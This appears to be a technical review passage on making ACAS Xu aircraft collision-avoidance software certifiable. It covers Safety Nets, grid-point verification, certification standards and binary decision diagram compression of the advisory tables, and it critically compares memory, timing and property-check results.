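They report that the Safety Net reduces the size by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but they compare both systems with the 4 GiB that they say ACAS X needs. The HCAS table is far smaller because the speeds are fixed. At five four-byte scores per state, it takes up 43 MB, so the Safety Net is only about nine times smaller. The same calculation for VCAS gives a factor of about six.

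Even this comparison favours the Safety Net, because the table stores all the scores and the Safety Net returns only the best advisory. A plain list of the best advisories, with one byte per state, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding Safety Nets and contain no errors. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but using half a byte per state would reduce the list to about 17 MiB.

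The design might still save memory on a larger table. The standard's horizontal tables have 449 million states, so a list of advisories would take up 449 MB. If networks could get 99.65% of those states right, as they did for HCAS, the store would have about 1.6 million entries and take up 33 MB at 21 bytes each. At the VCAS rate, it would take up about 210 MB. Nobody has shown which rate is realistic for the full tables, and Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a certified system.

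### Grid points and the space between them

The German team ran the networks on every grid point and stored the points where the answer was wrong. This is much simpler than using a verifier on every box, but it proves less, because a network can be right at two neighbouring grid points and wrong between them.

Suppose that the table advises weak left at ranges of 8,000 and 9,000 ft, with the other variables fixed. Suppose also that, in the network, the cost of clear of conflict minus the cost of weak left is

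|ρ − 8,500| − 300

where ρ is the range in feet. A ReLU network can calculate this exactly. At both grid points the difference is 200, so weak left is cheaper and the network agrees with the table. At 8,500 ft the difference is −300, and the network advises clear of conflict. It does so everywhere between 8,200 and 8,800 ft. A check of the grid points finds no error, whereas a verifier that checks the whole box does.

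Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each state to the nearest grid point before the software uses the store or the network, so the network never receives an input between grid points, such as 8,500 ft. The guarantee then covers every state, but the network's output is no longer smooth, as in Jia and Rinard's experiment. The combined system may also differ from the original, which according to Christensen and colleagues interpolates between grid points.

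Checking grid points is stricter in one respect, because it requires the table's exact advisory at each point, while the box method accepts any advisory found at the box's corners.

### The certification argument

Damour and colleagues also outlined how a manufacturer could justify a Safety Net to a regulator. They used an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim to evidence and records the reasons for doubting it. The complete case has 120 elements. Five of the researchers developed the approach further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022). They wrote general patterns of argument to match a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, then applied them to ACAS Xu.

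The main claims and the evidence for them are as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are correct and complete | The standardized tables, and requirements for the network and the store derived from them | Review |
| The network has learned the table well | Records of the training and agreement rates over the whole table | Measurement |
| The developers have found and handled every situation where the network is unreliable | A verification result for every box, and a store containing the boxes that failed | Formal proof |
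| The complete system does its job | Simulated encounters flown with the Safety Net and with the table | Simulation |

The argument depends on treating the table as the specification. Regulators and industry have already accepted the table, so a developer who proves agreement in every box has checked the network against its requirements for every possible input, which no set of tests could do. By contrast, Damour and colleagues consider the ten properties of Katz and colleagues, which have no explicit link to the standard, insufficient for certification.

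Formal proof therefore mainly supports the third claim. It does not show that the table itself is safe, and a Safety Net also reproduces the table's faults. The assurance case uses simulations to address a related doubt, that standardized data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity. The developers would also have to test the code that searches the store and switches between the store and the network.

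Gabreau and colleagues caution that the argument is their own interpretation of an unfinished standard. No regulator has approved it.

### Learned functions and the software rules

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains why a neural network does not fit DO-178C, the software standard that ACAS Xu equipment must meet.

A network's behaviour comes from training data instead of written requirements. Engineers cannot trace a weight to a requirement, because no weight has a meaning on its own. The usual measure of test coverage, which shows the parts of a program that tests have never run, is also not useful for a network. A network performs nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

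*A Safety Net* solves the first problem, since the table gives the required output for every grid point. It partly solves the second, because engineers can trace the network as a whole, but not its individual weights, to the table. Proof over every box is a far better measure of completeness than code coverage.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that RTCA published in 2011, lets developers use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. They must express each property they prove in a notation with a precise meaning, justify their assumptions, and show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports that a false property is true. They must still run some tests on the aircraft's hardware.

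The soundness condition would rule out Reluplex as published in 2017 because of its rounding errors. The developer would also have to account for rounding in the aircraft's own software. DO-333 replaces only certain kinds of evidence within DO-178C and has no rules for judging training data or a learning process.

### New guidance for machine learning

EUROCAE and SAE, an American standards body, are writing those rules in a joint standard called ED-324/ARP6983 (formerly AS6983). It adds steps for managing data, training a network and checking that it behaves the same on aircraft hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the first edition was due in mid-2026, and Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in their 2026 study.

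The first edition of the new standard is to cover only software at levels C and D. DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. The FAA requires level B for ACAS Xa. If regulators treat ACAS Xu the same way, the first edition will not cover its network. The working group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

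EASA imposes a similar limit. Its current concept paper (2024) describes what it expects of developers who use machine learning, but EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. This seems reasonable for a Safety Net, because the network alone chooses the advisory wherever the store has no entry.

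Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets several of EASA's objectives by design. One, LM-04, requires a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. The usual statistical limits are too loose to be useful for large networks. If a Safety Net rounds its inputs, none are new, so the difference is zero. Two others, LM-10 and IMP-11, require developers to verify the network against its requirements, first after training and again in its final form. Developers can do this by checking every grid point, provided they repeat the check on the final software.

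In June 2026, EASA released a proposed new edition for consultation. It covers artificial intelligence more generally and splits LM-04 into a limit established before training and a check after it. According to Christensen and colleagues, a Safety Net satisfies the second part, but the first is still difficult for large networks.

The FAA agrees with each manufacturer on the evidence needed for a particular application. In its 2024 roadmap, it accepts networks that stay fixed after training as a starting point, excludes those that keep learning in flight, and recommends beginning with functions whose failure would do little harm. Collins Aerospace has reached an agreement with the FAA on the evidence for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. That function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the recommendation.

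The FAA has also criticized the draft joint standard for focusing on how developers build a network instead of how it performs. It wants evidence of the network's accuracy, its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A Safety Net provides much of this evidence directly, but a manufacturer would still have to persuade the FAA to accept a network two levels above the one it agreed on with Collins.

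## Compressing the table without error, 2026

*A Safety Net* repairs a network with pieces of the table. In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues at the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO and the research centre ONERA in Toulouse compressed the standard's five horizontal tables into binary decision diagrams, without using a network. The diagrams take up about 12 MB and give the same best advisory as the tables in all 449 million states.

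### How a decision diagram works

A binary decision diagram finds an answer by asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. Boniol and colleagues illustrate it with the function

(x and y) or (y and z)

Suppose a system orders a turn whenever this function is true, where x means the intruder is ahead, y means it is near, and z means it is converging. A lookup table for the function has 2³ = 8 entries. A decision tree that tests x, then y, then z has seven tests and eight leaves, so it is no smaller than the table.

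The tree becomes a diagram once questions whose answers both lead to the same result are removed and identical parts are merged. Asking about x, then y, then z leaves four questions. The question about y has to appear twice because the result depends only on y when x is true, but also on z when x is false. Starting with y leaves only three questions.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the intruder near (y)? | No turn | Ask about x |
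| Is it ahead (x)? | Ask about z | Turn |
| Is it converging (z)? | No turn | Turn |

Every extra variable doubles the size of a table, but the diagram may grow much more slowly if large regions share the same answer. For a given order of questions, each function has exactly one fully simplified diagram, so a computer can check whether two functions are the same by comparing their diagrams.

### From the table to 30 questions

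The diagram tests one bit at a time, but each ACAS Xu variable has more than two possible values, so Boniol and colleagues number each variable's grid values and write the numbers in binary. Range and the two angles have about 40 values each and need six bits each. The two speeds and τ have 10 to 12 values each and need four bits each, for a total of 30 bits per state.

Ordinary binary can give neighbouring states very different codes. For example, grid steps 31 and 32 are 011111 and 100000, which differ in all six bits. The team instead used Gray code, in which consecutive numbers always differ in one bit, so 31 is 010000 and 32 is 110000. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, and similar codes make them more likely to share parts of the diagram.

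For each advisory, the program collects the codes of all the states in which the table gives that advisory and merges them into one diagram. It also searches for a better order of questions as it goes. For the table used when a strong right turn is in force, reordering cut the number of questions from 902,180 to 483,638. When the team restarted the search from the new order, the result hardly changed. The team takes this as a sign that the order is close to the best possible, though a different search method might still find a better one.

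The new order puts the bits for τ at the end. Boniol and colleagues infer from this that τ has little influence on the advisory, and that splitting the networks by τ may have been a poor choice. The order is weak evidence for this, because four of the six bits for range also come near the end, and range certainly influences the advisory. Julian and colleagues also had a different reason for splitting the network: to make each evaluation faster.

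Every state has exactly one best advisory, so the program can drop the largest of the five diagrams. If none of the other four advisories applies, the fifth must. Two extra bits at the top select which advisory to check. A lookup therefore takes at most four passes of 32 questions, or 128 in total. One benchmark network performs 13,000 multiplications.

Finally, the team converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the code's output with every entry in the tables. They found no differences.

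### How much of the saving comes from the diagrams

Each table takes up 944 MB and its diagram between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, which makes the diagram 340 to 520 times smaller. But the table stores five scores per state, while the diagram stores only the best advisory. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing the table's size by ten, to 94 MB, for a fair comparison. The diagrams are then 34 to 52 times smaller.

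A list of best advisories could be even smaller, since three bits are enough to distinguish five advisories. The sizes below are for all five tables together.

| Representation | Size | Best advisory | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard's tables | 4,720 MB | Exact | Exact |
| List of advisories, one byte each | 449 MB | Exact | None |
| List of advisories, three bits each | 168 MB | Exact | None |
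| Decision diagrams | 11.9 MB | Exact | None |
| 45 benchmark networks | 2.4 MB | Approximate | Approximate |

The diagrams are about 14 times smaller than the three-bit list. The networks are five times smaller than the diagrams, and they also output scores.

### Running times

The team timed ten million random lookups for the case where a strong right turn is in force. The original tables did not fit on the four embedded boards, so only the networks and the diagram ran there. The table gives average times in microseconds.

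| Computer | Network | Diagram | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Intel Core i7 | 1.58 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 7.4 | 70 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 71.6 | 2.9 | 25 |
| StarFive RISC-V board | 279 | 5.4 | 52 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 3.1 | 63 |

The diagram is clearly faster on average, as expected, because it does less work. Some measurements are harder to trust. The fastest network evaluation on the desktop took nine nanoseconds, which is too short for 13,000 multiplications, so some of the timed calls cannot have run a whole network. The original table took 123 microseconds per lookup on the desktop, although reading one entry from memory normally takes a fraction of a microsecond. The program may have spent most of that time moving data into memory.

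Boniol and colleagues also say that the diagram's running time is more predictable. But on the desktop, its slowest lookup took 2.6 milliseconds, almost 6,000 times the average. Answering at most 128 questions cannot take that long, so the operating system probably interrupted the program. The networks' times varied even more on the boards. A network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so most of that variation must also come from the software around it. For certification, a developer would calculate an upper limit on the running time instead of measuring it. ANITI describes a tool, ACETONE, that generates C code from a network in a form that allows this calculation.

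In the clearest timing result, a programmable chip running the diagram without an operating system completed every lookup in 1.2 to 2.2 microseconds. However, the diagram filled more than 70% of the chip's built-in memory.

Speed matters in ACAS Xu mainly because the system may need hundreds of evaluations per second. Even on the slowest board, 500 network evaluations would take about a quarter of a second on average. Most of those evaluations are used to combine scores for several intruders and possible states, which the diagrams cannot do.

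### The benchmark networks against the later tables

Boniol and colleagues also compared the lookup tables with five of the benchmark networks, the first for each previous advisory. The table shows how often each network's advisory matched the lookup table's, assuming the networks are numbered in the usual order.

| Advisory in force | Where the table says clear of conflict | Where the table orders a turn |
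|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

The first column of percentages is not very informative, because a program that always output "clear of conflict" would score 100% there. The second column is much more important, and Boniol and colleagues think it shows a systematic weakness of neural networks in the regions that matter most for safety.

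The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The networks learned from the early prototype table, which had 120 million states, or about 2.7 million for each network. The later tables have about 9 million states for each combination of previous advisory and τ. The test therefore includes many states that were not in the training data, and the developers had also changed the scores. When compared with the table it learned from, the first network of Julian and colleagues matched at least 90% of turns.

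The penalty on clear of conflict may also contribute, but it cannot be the main cause. Julian and colleagues removed it from some training data and added it back in software, so comparing a network trained on that data directly with the table would make the network look worse than it is. However, the penalty applies only when a turn is in force, and agreement on turns is lowest for the network with no turn in force.

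The test itself may also have lowered the figures. The first network for each previous advisory is the one for τ = 0, and the paper does not state whether the test used only states with τ = 0. If the test used whole tables, it included states that the software would have passed to other networks.

Training appears to be a large part of the problem. In the box-by-box checks that ANITI reported in 2023, three other sets of networks passed in more boxes than the benchmark networks did.

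Despite these objections, the comparison shows that a manufacturer could not use the benchmark networks in place of the standard's tables. It does not show how serious the errors would be, because it counts a weak left turn in place of a strong one the same as a turn in the wrong direction. It also does not show how well new networks trained on the current tables would do.

### The ten properties on the tables

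To check a property, the program builds one diagram for the states the property covers and another for the advisories it allows. It then combines them with the table's diagram to find covered states where the table gives a forbidden advisory. If it finds none, the property holds. Any state it finds is a counterexample. The team confirmed the counterexamples by looking them up in the original tables.

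They describe the same check on the tables themselves as computationally prohibitive, but a computer can routinely go through 90 million entries, and they did this when they compared the C code with every entry.

Four of the ten properties (φ₁, φ₂, φ₅ and φ₇) failed on at least two of the five tables. Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved for the networks with Reluplex do not hold for the tables. However, comparing the failures with the exact definitions by Katz and colleagues shows that none of them contradicts a Reluplex proof.

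φ₁ limits the score of clear of conflict, and φ₂ requires that this score not be the worst. The diagrams contain no scores, so they cannot test either property as written, and the paper does not explain what the team tested instead. Both properties cover the same inputs, and their results are identical on all five tables. This would make sense if the team had checked in both cases whether the table advises clear of conflict, which is a stricter requirement. The failures would then mean only that the table sometimes orders a turn for a slow intruder more than ten miles away. At the speeds in question, the two aircraft could meet in about 50 seconds, so such a turn may be reasonable.

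If this reading is right, the tables and networks also disagree in the other direction on φ₂. With a weak left or weak right turn in force, the tables always rank clear of conflict best in this region. According to the 2026 competition results, at least 16 of the 18 networks for those two advisories rank it worst somewhere there. Katz and colleagues explained such violations by a preference for the advisory in force, but on this reading the tables show no sign of that preference in this region.

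The other failures come from applying a property more widely than Katz and colleagues did. They stated each of φ₅ to φ₁₀ for a single network, with one previous advisory and one value of τ. The table below separates the original case for each property from the others.

| | Original network | Table with the same advisory in force | Other tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₅ | Proved | Holds | Fails for weak right and strong right |
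| φ₆ | Proved | Holds | Holds |
| φ₇ | Violated | Holds | Fails for weak left and weak right |
| φ₈ | Violated | Holds | Does not apply |
| φ₉ | Proved | Holds | Holds |
| φ₁₀ | Proved | Holds | Holds |

In the original cases, the tables satisfy all six properties. Two discrepancies remain, φ₇ and φ₈, and in both the network fails by advising a turn that the property forbids 100 seconds before vertical separation is lost. Repairing a network to satisfy φ₅ to φ₁₀ in their original cases would therefore not require it to contradict the later tables at any grid point.

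φ₃ and φ₄ hold on all five tables, but three networks violate them when no turn is in force and at least 60 seconds of vertical separation remain. This could be another discrepancy, if the check on the tables included those values of τ. The paper does not list the values it used, but it must have limited them for some properties. When no turn is in force, φ₅ requires a strong right turn in states where φ₇ forbids any strong turn, and the table could not satisfy both at the same τ.

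A property that holds for a table is also a weaker guarantee than one that holds for a network, because the table check covers only the grid points inside a region. If the 39 bearings are evenly spaced, they are about 9.5 degrees apart, so the region for φ₃, which extends 3.4 degrees to either side of the nose, contains only one of them. A real state inside the region may also round to a grid point outside it, which the check does not cover. If a region contains no grid points, the property passes automatically.

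Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property to show that diagrams can handle conditions that relate two variables. The property requires a "clear of conflict" advisory when the intruder is directly behind the ownship and no faster, and it holds on all five tables. This requirement is easy to meet, since such an intruder never catches up. Reluplex could also handle the condition on the two speeds, because that condition is a linear inequality.

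### What is lost without the scores

Boniol and colleagues state that their diagrams work for a single intruder but not for several, because ACAS Xu combines the costs for all the intruders before it chooses an advisory. If the diagram gives a left turn for one intruder and a right turn for another, the software cannot tell without the costs which turn is more urgent, or whether flying straight would be safer than either.

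The same problem arises with a single intruder when the sensors are imperfect. If the diagrams returned clear of conflict for one possible state and strong left for another, choosing between them could not produce the weak left turn that the weighted costs might favour. The software also could not make its in-flight adjustments. Equipment that used only the diagrams would probably fail the standard's test suite, because the suite compares costs.

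A diagram could also store the scores, but it might be very large. Boniol and colleagues estimate that the scores would need about 15 more bits. The diagrams are small because millions of neighbouring states have the same best advisory, whereas their scores often differ slightly. Rounding the scores would create more repetition, but the compression would no longer be exact. The team suggests, but has not tested, first removing the large regions where the advisory is obviously clear of conflict, to make room for scores elsewhere.

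### Whether the application needed neural networks

The original argument for a network was that the table was too large for aircraft computers. If ACAS Xu needed only the best advisory, that argument would have been weak even in 2016. At three bits per state, a list of best advisories for the prototype table would have taken 45 MB, well below the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered small enough. Boniol and colleagues store the best advisories for the standard's larger tables in 12 MB.

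Preserving the scores was always the difficulty. Origami compression preserved them but could not shrink the table to 120 MB. Julian and colleagues also tried decision trees, which divide the states by a series of thresholds and store average scores at the end of each branch. Trees of up to 100 MB changed the best advisory in more than 6% of states, while the 2.4 MB network changed it in about 2%. The trees' typical score error was also more than three times the network's. Of the methods they tried, only the network kept usable scores in so little memory.

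The diagrams are therefore a stronger alternative to the Safety Net than to the network alone. Diagrams and Safety Nets both guarantee only the best advisory, but the diagrams need no neural network verifier and, by Boniol and colleagues' figures, take up far less memory. A Safety Net still provides approximate scores wherever it uses the network, although no proof covers them. No published method appears to preserve the exact scores of the standard's tables in less than 120 MB.
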